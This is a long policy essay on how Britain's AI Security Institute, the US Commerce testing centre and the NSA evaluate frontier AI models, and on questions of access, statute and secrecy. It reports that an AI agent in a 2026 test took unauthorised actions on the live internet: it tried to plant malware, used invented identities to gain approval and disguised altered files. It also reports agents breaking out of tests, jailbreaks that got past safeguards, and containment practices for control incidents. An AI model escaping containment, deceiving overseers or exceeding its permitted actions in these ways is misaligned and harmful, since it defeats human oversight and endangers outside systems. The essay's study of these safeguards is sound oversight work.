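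The institute's most visible influence on policy concerned loss of control over AI rather than misuse. In late November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained "highly uncertain". Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He said he would seek an international agreement on AI when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. His argument was mainly about loss of control, although he also wanted to keep the technology away from "bad actors".

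The institute's first published evaluations therefore took six months, and these two cases of government action took about three years. Earlier findings may have led to secret action, and developers had long used the institute's results to fix their safeguards. It also took three years partly because models only recently became capable enough to cause alarm. Even so, a government that founded such a body today could not expect it to influence national decisions within a few months.

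### When a test reaches the live internet

Testing carries risks of its own. During tests in July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) took 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* describes what appears to be the same incident. Anthropic's Mythos reportedly tried to plant malware and used invented identities to get people's approval for what it was doing. It later altered files so that they would appear harmless. Researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour.

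Nobody had told the model to do these things, so the incident is closer to misalignment than to misuse. It still matters to any body that tests for misuse, because the tests create dangerous conditions. Researchers often remove a model's usual restrictions and give it a difficult task, sometimes an attack. If they also leave it connected to the outside world, safety depends on noticing bad behaviour quickly, and an hour is a long delay because software can send messages and upload files in seconds.

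Testers can avoid most of this danger by disconnecting the network, and AISI ran all its Zero Energy tests with the internet off. But a sealed test cannot fully show how an agent would treat real people and services. AISI said it had not previously seen autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without prompting, and a sealed test might have missed some of that behaviour. Dangerous tests therefore need containment, staff who watch them as they run, and a plan for warning outsiders if something escapes. A testing body needs these precautions before its first serious test, and they make it more expensive.

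### The argument over voluntary access

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, and that only legislation could change that.

Supporters can reply that consent has worked well. In April 2026 AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing. It published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that AISI was among a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable, before their release.

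Developers also benefit from the arrangement. AISI's testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and Xander Davies, who leads that work, says companies use such findings to strengthen their systems. Because AISI cannot fine a company, its staff can discuss a fault openly with the engineers who will fix it.

The institute has earned some of this trust by hiring people whom developers respect. Its leaders have included former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it pays up to £145,000 a year for non-senior posts, far less than AI companies offer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and say that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, its free testing software. Outsiders can examine both the software and the results AISI publishes.

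AISI's close ties with industry also raise doubts about its independence. Ian Hogarth, its chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his shares after joining. The sale removed a clear conflict of interest, but staff may still return to the companies they have tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that anyone who audits AI companies disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry.

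Events in September 2026 exposed the main weakness of access by consent. The White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported on a letter from that month in which AISI said no organisation outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access resumed after 17 days. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

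Seventeen days is nearly three times as long as AISI had taken to report on Mythos Preview. If a company had released a dangerous model during those seventeen days, British officials would have had to rely on the judgement of the developer or American agencies. Narayan conceded that anyone reliant on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A British law would only partly solve this problem. Parliament could require developers to provide a model for testing before offering it to British customers, and fine companies that refused. But the most advanced developers are American. If their government told them to withhold a model from British testers, they could comply with both countries by delaying its British release. Britain would then have neither the product nor a chance to test it. The law would be more useful when the company itself was reluctant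 to provide the model.

Legal powers might also give AISI better access to information. The Star reports that its researchers receive no information about how companies train their best models. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments using private information usually depend on individually negotiated contracts, and that developers can strongly influence their timing, scope and publication. A company could offer a short test just before release, when a serious finding would be most awkward to act on. A statute could set minimum terms, such as how many weeks the tester gets and what it may publish.

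AISI cannot stop a release, whatever it finds. According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons in May 2026 that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. That is partly a complaint about the lack of a regulator, since AISI was never meant to block products. But if AISI told ministers that a model could help make a weapon, they would likewise have to find another legal power to stop its release or persuade the company to withhold it.

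The government has considered going further. Antony Declercq, a former AISI official, led the government's work on designing institutions to regulate AI security, according to his RAND profile. In October 2026 Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that his announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported.

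The lack of a statute also leaves AISI dependent on ministers. In less than two years they have changed its name and moved it to another part of government. A future government could cut its budget or remove a subject from its remit without asking Parliament to change the law. With no statute to pass or amend, Sunak was able to create the institute within months, and Burnham was able to move it next to his own office.

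On balance, the British case supports starting with voluntary access. AISI built its expertise and its relations with developers without waiting for Parliament, and a new regulator without skilled staff could have done little with legal powers. The case for keeping the arrangement unchanged is weaker after September 2026. A minimum right to test models sold in Britain would protect AISI if a developer changed its mind about granting access, and Parliament could leave fines and release decisions to a separate regulator.

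## The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre

On 1 November 2023, the US Commerce Department announced a new US AI Safety Institute, to be led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Britain launched its own testing institute the same month. The US institute's first tasks, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), were to help develop standards for testing AI models and to provide places where researchers could evaluate new risks. It has since changed its name twice, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

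### Why a standards agency

NIST cannot license or fine AI companies. It measures things and writes voluntary guidance for firms. It also has experience testing commercial software. Since 2017, developers of facial recognition systems have voluntarily sent NIST their algorithms, which it ranks by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and races. Brookings argued that a testing body inside NIST could do the same for general-purpose AI models.

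The comparison is weaker for misuse. A company with an accurate product gains customers from a good ranking, but few people choose a chatbot because it gives little help with weapons. Developers have other reasons to cooperate with a government tester, such as free expert help in finding faults and good relations with officials who might otherwise ask for regulation.

NIST's position gave the institute quick access to industry. In February 2024, the Commerce Department announced a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups to work on guidelines. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to let the institute test their major new models before and after release.

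The institute published its first results on 19 November 2024, a little over a year after the Commerce Department announced its creation. It had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with the British institute. The model had improved in biology, cyber attack and software development, and the testers got past its safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model answer questions it should refuse). The two institutes published a second joint report, on OpenAI's o1, on 18 December, 13 days after OpenAI released the full model. Officials who relied on the published report would therefore have learned of any danger too late to prevent the release, though the developer and other agencies may have heard earlier.

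As part of a standards agency, the centre leads only unclassified evaluations, according to its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. When it tests for weapons risks, it therefore needs other agencies to tell it whether a model's answer would help an attacker.

### The TRAINS taskforce

The institute's main attempt to bring those agencies together was the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it set up in November 2024 and chaired. The taskforce covered radiological and nuclear security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names its first members:

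- the Department of Defense, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA
- the Department of Energy, with ten of its laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency

The members were to lend experts and facilities, and to jointly develop new tests, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises. On paper this was close to what a threat assessment needs, because the institute had access to models, the laboratories knew what a weapon requires, and CISA worked with critical infrastructure operators.

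The taskforce's first members were less able to assess intent. The NSA was the only one whose main work is intelligence. The Commerce Department expected the taskforce to grow, but the first list included neither the FBI nor the CIA, and without them the taskforce would have had little idea how many people were planning an attack.

As chair, the institute also depended on the taskforce members' goodwill. It was a year old, had about $10 million a year, and was coordinating some of the largest security and research bodies in the country. Its authority came partly from President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI, which the taskforce was meant to put into practice. President Trump replaced that memorandum in June 2026 with one whose section on AI threats mentions security officials but not the centre, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security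 Concerns Grow*, which reprints a *Wall Street Journal* report of 9 June 2026.

In November 2026 the centre's web page still listed coordination with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies among its tasks. The president can issue a memorandum directing those agencies to take part, but the listing itself does not oblige them to.

### From safety to standards

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later ordered a review of everything done under it. The institute survived, but in June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that he would give it a new name and purpose, turning it into a "pro-innovation, pro-science" centre (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*).

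The centre kept its work on misuse. Its web page commits it to concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also has to compare American and foreign AI systems, look for hidden weaknesses in foreign ones, and oppose foreign rules that the United States considers burdensome. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) gave the centre five focus areas, two of them about getting more people to use American AI, at home and abroad. This promotional role may make it awkward for the centre to publish evidence that an American system is dangerous.

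By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations but published only a small share of them. The published evaluations increasingly covered Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In May 2026 the centre put a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the best American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

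Parts of these reports, such as the comparisons of cost and adoption, are more relevant to commercial competition than to attacks. The estimate of the gap is more useful for assessing threats. Chinese companies release the weights of many of their best models, so the gap suggests how soon attackers could run an equivalent of a closed American model.

The centre also gained access to more American models, going from agreements with two developers in 2024 to five in May 2026. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had been renegotiated and were still in force, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

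The centre received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a page from Granted AI, a company that helps people apply for grants. The total is well documented, but the year-by-year figures come from that page alone. If they are right, the centre had the same budget to test five companies' models as it once had to test two.

The quality of the centre's unpublished work is hard to judge. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared the credits in the technical documents that OpenAI and Anthropic release alongside their models. The documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none that the American centre found. The absence of credits is only modest evidence, because a company might leave out findings that the centre wanted to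 keep private, but it is consistent with the difference in funding between the two bodies.

### Four months in 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of the centre, but the White House forced him out four days later. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that some officials believed the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. Chris Fall, who had worked at the Department of Energy and the White House science office, replaced Burns.

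Fall had been in charge for only a few weeks when the centre announced the May agreements. White House officials then told the centre to take the announcement down while they finished Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. Taking it down did not cancel the agreements, and the centre continued to evaluate models internally. But other governments and researchers could no longer see on the centre's site which companies had promised it access.

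The following week, administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the executive order, according to unnamed sources cited by the *Wall Street Journal*. A White House spokeswoman responded that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that the whole administration was working closely together.

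There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A report that describes exactly how a model broke into a network could help attackers as well as defenders. The new order had also just created a classified process for measuring the same abilities, and public results might have contradicted the secret ones. These arguments support withholding details, or delaying a report until someone has fixed the flaw, but they are much less convincing as reasons to withhold every assessment, including those of models that anyone can download and test.

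Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, made a similar point on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd praised the NSA's expertise and supported the effort to secure infrastructure. He asked the administration to let the NSA and the centre work together and to allow publication "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

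Fall resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The Commerce Department confirmed his departure and named NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as acting head (SC Media, *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*). Accounts of the departure differ. In a letter to Lutnick of 13 August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote that Fall had resigned, but elsewhere in the letter he wrote that, according to public reporting, the White House had ousted Fall (Khanna, 2026).

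The centre had three heads between April and July, and the third also had to run all of NIST. In November it still had no permanent director. Outside agencies and developers deciding whether to trust the centre with sensitive information had to consider that whoever gave them assurances might be gone within weeks.

### What the centre still published

The halt was shorter and narrower than the first reports suggested. On 17 July, 38 days after the *Wall Street Journal* story, the centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the world's most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. Its cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of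 the American models used for comparison, and anyone who runs the model on their own computers can get round them.

Six days later the centre and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The company had released the model on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July, so defenders received the results a few days before attackers could expect to download the weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main tests. In one, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable American models achieved it in 20 cases on average.

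The other test was The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that the British institute also used. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. No model had completed it before April. A single success is weak evidence, and the network had no active defenders. Still, the result gave governments an early sign of how quickly such abilities reach models that cannot be withdrawn once released.

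As of late November 2026, NIST's list of the centre's work also includes an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. Every model assessment listed after June is of a Chinese model. The separate reports on American models date from 2024, so the centre had largely stopped publishing those well before Cairncross intervened. Outsiders cannot know which further reports it would otherwise have issued.

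The centre's assessments of Chinese models also changed in content. The administration's own AI Action Plan of July 2025 had directed the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to publish its findings as appropriate. Khanna complained that the latest assessments had dropped the subject. Propaganda is outside catastrophic misuse, but the omission shows that a report can appear on time and still lack a finding readers had come to expect.

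On 16 October the centre, CISA and the NSA's AI security centre issued the most substantial document of the autumn, which was about accidents. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents, according to National Law Review. It followed a summer in which agents from American companies had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. If a hacker hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, the resulting actions count as instructed and fall outside the definition.

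The document is therefore more about misalignment than misuse, but it also applies to misuse tests like the British one that reached the live internet. Testers should assume that an agent will find any gap in its containment. They should give it the least access it needs, restrict its network connections to an approved list, and watch it with monitors it cannot reach. After an incident they should shut the agent down, pause similar ones, keep the evidence, and check that the repaired controls would have caught what happened. After meeting any legal reporting duties, they should also share details of incidents and near misses with the centre and the NSA.

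Developers don't have to follow that last recommendation, but if they do, the centre will receive information from inside companies that it would not get from model testing alone. The National Law Review article predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, which could bring them into contracts, insurance forms and lawsuits. Standards agencies usually influence companies this way when they have no power to compel them.

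### Closer to the White House

In September 2026 Trump began to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and the centre took its third name soon afterwards. He also put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News carried the story, *AP sources* (2026), which relies on two anonymous former officials.

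Critics fear that political appointees could now alter or suppress findings on subjects from cybersecurity to biological weapons, perhaps to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. He wanted officials to explain such decisions publicly. Others think closer contact with the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, according to the full report in Head Topics, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

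The hopeful view has some support from Britain, where the institute moved into the prime minister's office in 2026 and received a large increase in funding. But that move was formal and public, and the institute kept its leaders and continued to publish. Nobody has published the terms of the American arrangement. Staff who report formally to one office and informally to another may not know whose instructions to follow when the two disagree, and Congress may not know whom to question.

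The critics may overstate how much independence the centre had left to lose. The White House had already removed one director, taken down an announcement and stopped publication while the centre reported only to the Commerce Department. The promised benefits had not arrived by November either, when the centre still had an acting head and $10 million a year. A permanent director with a published remit and a larger budget would be good evidence for the hopeful view. The clearest evidence for the critics' view would be an unfavourable report on an American model that only officials had seen, which would be difficult to discover.

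### The missing statute

No act of Congress created the centre. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who led a House taskforce on AI, tried with colleagues in 2024 to establish and fund it through a spending bill, and in February 2025 he promised to introduce legislation again. The next month, Brookings described the centre as established "on a temporary basis" and urged Congress to authorise it permanently, with adequate money and well-paid, nonpartisan experts. The centre still had no founding law during the upheavals of 2026.

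Such a law could have prevented some of what happened. Congress could have fixed the centre's name and purpose, required it to publish at least a summary of each assessment, and obliged other agencies to work with it. Officials would then have needed Congress's agreement to change those things, whereas in 2025 and 2026 they needed only an announcement or an instruction. A law might not have kept either director in the job, since presidents have wide power over who runs the executive branch. It also would not have guaranteed funding, which Congress decides every year.

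Britain's institute has no statute either, but it has far more money and a public record of results on the newest models, because successive prime ministers wanted it to succeed. The lack of a statute therefore does not by itself explain the American centre's weakness. A body without a statute can do well while its government supports it. The American centre lost that support within months, as misjudging the models it tested was becoming more dangerous and its work was becoming more useful to the agencies taking over its role.

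The drawbacks of a law are that it takes time to pass and can become outdated. A definition of the centre's work written in 2024 might have been outdated by 2026, when testers were dealing with agents that attack networks on their own. Congress could reduce that problem by writing into law only the duties that should outlast any one administration and leaving the choice of tests to the centre's scientists.

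Another option is to put the scientists at some distance from the department. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research and development centre, which works for a government agency under a long-term agreement but has some of the flexibility of a private employer. Its staff could outlast a change of director more easily than the staff of a small office inside NIST. But the sponsoring agency would still pay for the work, and officials could withhold the results unless the agreement protected publication.

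## The National Security Agency and Executive Order 14409

The National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency within the US Department of Defense, breaks into foreign computer networks and helps defend American ones. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which AI models are good enough at hacking to need special handling before release. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos two months earlier had alarmed officials. Trump had called off the signing of a first version of the order because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The version he signed invites developers to cooperate but does not require it.

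### How the order works

In the White House text, Section 3 gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The benchmark is a secret process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which the model counts as a "covered frontier model". The framework sets out how developers can submit models and give the government early access. The order divides the work like this:

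| Task | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the benchmark and the framework | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cyber defence agency) | The White House chief of staff, through the national cyber director; the president's science and technology adviser; the Commerce Department, through NIST |
| Designate a covered frontier model | The NSA director | The national cyber director, the science adviser, the CISA director and, where appropriate, other defence officials |
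| Submit a model or grant early access | The developer, if it chooses | Nobody |
| Choose the "trusted partners" that get a model early | The developer and the government together | Nobody |

The Commerce Department's testing centre is part of NIST, so it can expect some say in how the benchmark works. But the NSA director does not have to consult NIST about a particular model. The centre, which is the country's main civilian tester, could therefore learn of a designation only after the director had made it.

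The order is unclear about how far the director's power extends. It mentions setting the threshold and then assigns "such a determination" to the director. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Rosen and O'Brien take this to mean that the director decides which models cross the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as letting the director both set the threshold and decide which models cross it.

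Suppose a developer wants to give a new model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March 2027. While the model is still in development, the developer can ask the government whether the model is covered. If the NSA director decides that it is, the developer can give officials access from 30 January. During that month, officials can study the model and help choose which firms receive it next. The developer might release it to the public weeks later or not at all.

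The 30 days end when the model goes to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe them as ending at public release, so the government may see the model earlier than those reports suggest. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer could offer a single day. The access must also come with protections for the company's secrets, including rules on who may use the model and what they may disclose.

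The order does not specify what a developer must do if the review finds something alarming. Theo Bearman, one of the researchers quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, wanted the framework to set clear expectations for this. He also warned that outside evaluators already struggle to reach firm conclusions in the time companies give them.

Section 3 also rules out any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer refuses to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short. The briefing also notes that the order provides no new money and does not specify what resources the benchmark needs.

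### Cyber capability only

The benchmark measures only hacking ability. A model that could guide someone through making a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The best general-purpose models tend to be strong in both biology and hacking, so the NSA would probably see most of them anyway, but its testers would still be looking only for hacking risks.

Bearman wanted the threshold to also cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities and the ability to speed up AI research. The government tests for weapons risks elsewhere, mainly at the Commerce centre and in the Energy Department's laboratories. There is some evidence that the biological risk is more than theoretical. According to CBS News, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had shut down several possible attempts by scientists to use its Claude models for research that could have led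 to biological weapons.

Another possible gap concerns models that companies keep for their own use. Joe O'Brien points out that developers run their most capable models internally first, and never release some of them. A company can ask about any model under development, but the 30-day access period depends on a planned release to partners, so it never starts if no such release is planned.

Even for cyber threats, a designation covers only what a model can do, which is one part of a threat assessment. The NSA probably knows more about foreign state hackers than any other part of the government. Section 3 does not direct it to combine that knowledge with the benchmark results, though it may do so in secret.

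### The finished framework

The administration says it met the deadline. An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

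Some details of the framework still became public. The White House had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic. Semafor's *View* cited a Politico report in which people familiar with the plans said the vetting would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper ones. Later in August, ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* reported that the White House had told leading developers it would exclude open-weight models from the testing programme.

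Agencies can still test an open-weight model after its release, but by then attackers will have it. The exclusion may also give a developer that dislikes government review a reason to publish a model's weights, although few companies would give away their best product just to avoid a voluntary test.

In early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". Other companies may have done the same without saying so. Neither companies nor the administration have to disclose who participated or publish the results.

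The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders could not find out which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point mattered in Britain, whose institute had reportedly lost access to new models for 17 days in September at the White House's request. Without the text, British officials could not tell whether that request was a single decision or a standing rule.

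### The NSA's AI centre

The NSA works with AI companies through its AI Security Center. By 16 October, the agency was calling it the Super Intelligence Security Center (NSA, 2026). The change followed an executive order of 29 September that directed agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

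The centre's formal tasks come from NSPM-11, the national security memorandum on AI that Trump signed three days after the order. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is addressed to 15 officials, including the heads of the CIA and the FBI but not the commerce secretary. It directs the NSA, through its AI centre, to work with the AI industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI technology, alongside the defence and energy secretaries and the director of national intelligence. The Congressional Research Service suggests this work could include sharing information, joint testing and research, and technical support.

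According to Small Wars Journal, these partnerships had to be set up within 120 days, a deadline that fell on 3 October. The journal also mentions a classified annex, so the centre may have further tasks that are not public.

These tasks are mostly about protecting AI systems from thieves and saboteurs, which is different from judging how criminals might misuse those systems. Each kind of work can help the other. Staff who have spent months helping a company secure its data centre will already know its engineers when the agency needs access to a model. But the company may hesitate to show its weak points to an agency that also reviews its products.

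The centre has at least one other large job. In spring 2026 General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command (the military's cyber operations force), set up a task force to work out how to run commercial AI models safely on top-secret networks. A Cyber Command officer leads it, and the centre provides most of the technical expertise, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. The same specialists may therefore have to test models for dangers and also help the military use them.

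On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Bethesda, Maryland, that the agency wanted "access to all the models". Kosiba did not name the companies taking part in the testing programme, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He also did not say whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model, or whether the early-access arrangement was fully running almost four weeks after the deadline.

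His wish goes well beyond the order, which covers only models above a threshold and leaves the choice to developers. His wish also mixes testing with purchasing, because the NSA wants the best models for its own analysts. According to ExecutiveGov, access could mean using a service hosted by the company or running the model on the government's own computers. The difference is important for a classified benchmark, because if testers type secret questions into a company's service, the company may be able to read them, and the test would then not stay secret for long.

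Meanwhile, the NSA is undergoing a major reorganisation. In September Rudd gave it 30 days to start replacing its directorates with five "mission centers", for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. The agency's leaders expected the speed of the change to "break things", according to officials cited by Matishak (2026) in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* reports that a source familiar with the plan expected the new structure to reach full capacity in January 2027. Former NSA director Paul Nakasone thought the overhaul was probably needed, but warned that its success would depend on how well the agency carried it out and on a workforce facing many retirements, according to Otto (2026) in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*.

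### The case for an intelligence agency

The NSA employs people to break into defended networks, so they can judge whether an attack that works in a simulation would work against a real, defended target. They also see how foreign states attack American systems, including methods that no security company has publicly described, and can build those methods into a secret test.

A civilian body would need years to build the same knowledge. When the Commerce centre announced its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said the centre lacked the staff and computing power that large technology companies have for rigorous testing (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). The NSA also already has secure buildings and staff with security clearances.

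The agency can also act on what it finds. Another memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-12, lets its director issue emergency directives to any agency that runs national security systems, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*. Britain's institute can only pass its results to the National Cyber Security Centre and hope that organisations follow the advice. If the NSA learned that a new model could defeat a common defence, it could order changes on the most sensitive government networks before the model came out, but it could not order a private hospital or water company to make them.

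Events since June support parts of this case. The three departments finished the framework in two months, and OpenAI submitted a model within about a month after that. But outsiders can confirm little beyond these dates, and they have no evidence that the secret benchmark is better than the public ones, although the NSA's experience makes that plausible.

The agency also cannot apply its expertise without a model to test. On 23 June, three weeks after Trump signed the order, parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) links this to a dispute between the company and the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, had been fighting in court to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". A civilian tester would not have belonged to the department that was in court against Anthropic.

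### Secrecy and its critics

In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy favours large developers, who have read the rules, over open-source developers, most of whom were left out of the preview. Because the framework excludes open-weight models, this is less of a problem for companies that publish their weights. It is still a problem for a smaller company with a closed model, which cannot plan a release around rules it has not seen.

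The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, made a separate request in a letter to the White House. Tim Harper, who works there, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

Semafor's columnist was less concerned about the secrecy. He conceded that nobody would accept secret tests for medicines or cars, but he thought the framework contained little worth hiding so far. He thought its real purpose was to give the government a head start on powerful models, and added that a government would want to keep any advantage in cyber attack or defence private.

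He is right about the test questions, because publishing them might show attackers which methods the NSA knows about. But the critics mostly want to know which models are covered, how long a review lasts, who can become a trusted partner and what happens when officials find a serious problem. A hacker would gain almost nothing from this information.

The secrecy hurts defenders too. A bank's security chief can read the British institute's detailed report on GPT-6 Astra and the official advice that followed, but no one is required to tell her whether the American review of Astra found anything, or even whether the NSA designated it. The week after Trump signed the order, officials told the Commerce centre to stop publishing its own assessments, which for a time removed an obvious alternative source of information.

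The NSA can work openly when it chooses. In October, its AI centre helped write the ten practices on control incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that members of a NIST consortium commented on the document. The document covered general precautions and did not assess any model, so it is only weak evidence that the agency would publish an awkward finding about an American product.

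### Whether the scheme is really voluntary

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies no longer have a free choice. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Altman said publicly that the government had asked for the limited release and that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for broad release.

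Lee (2026) had reached a similar conclusion by the end of June in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, opposes much of what Trump does, and its article is by Adam Conner, who also wrote the October list of open questions. But the facts he relies on are mostly public, and he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects that a president could approve one company's model and block a rival's without giving reasons or facing a court. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review.

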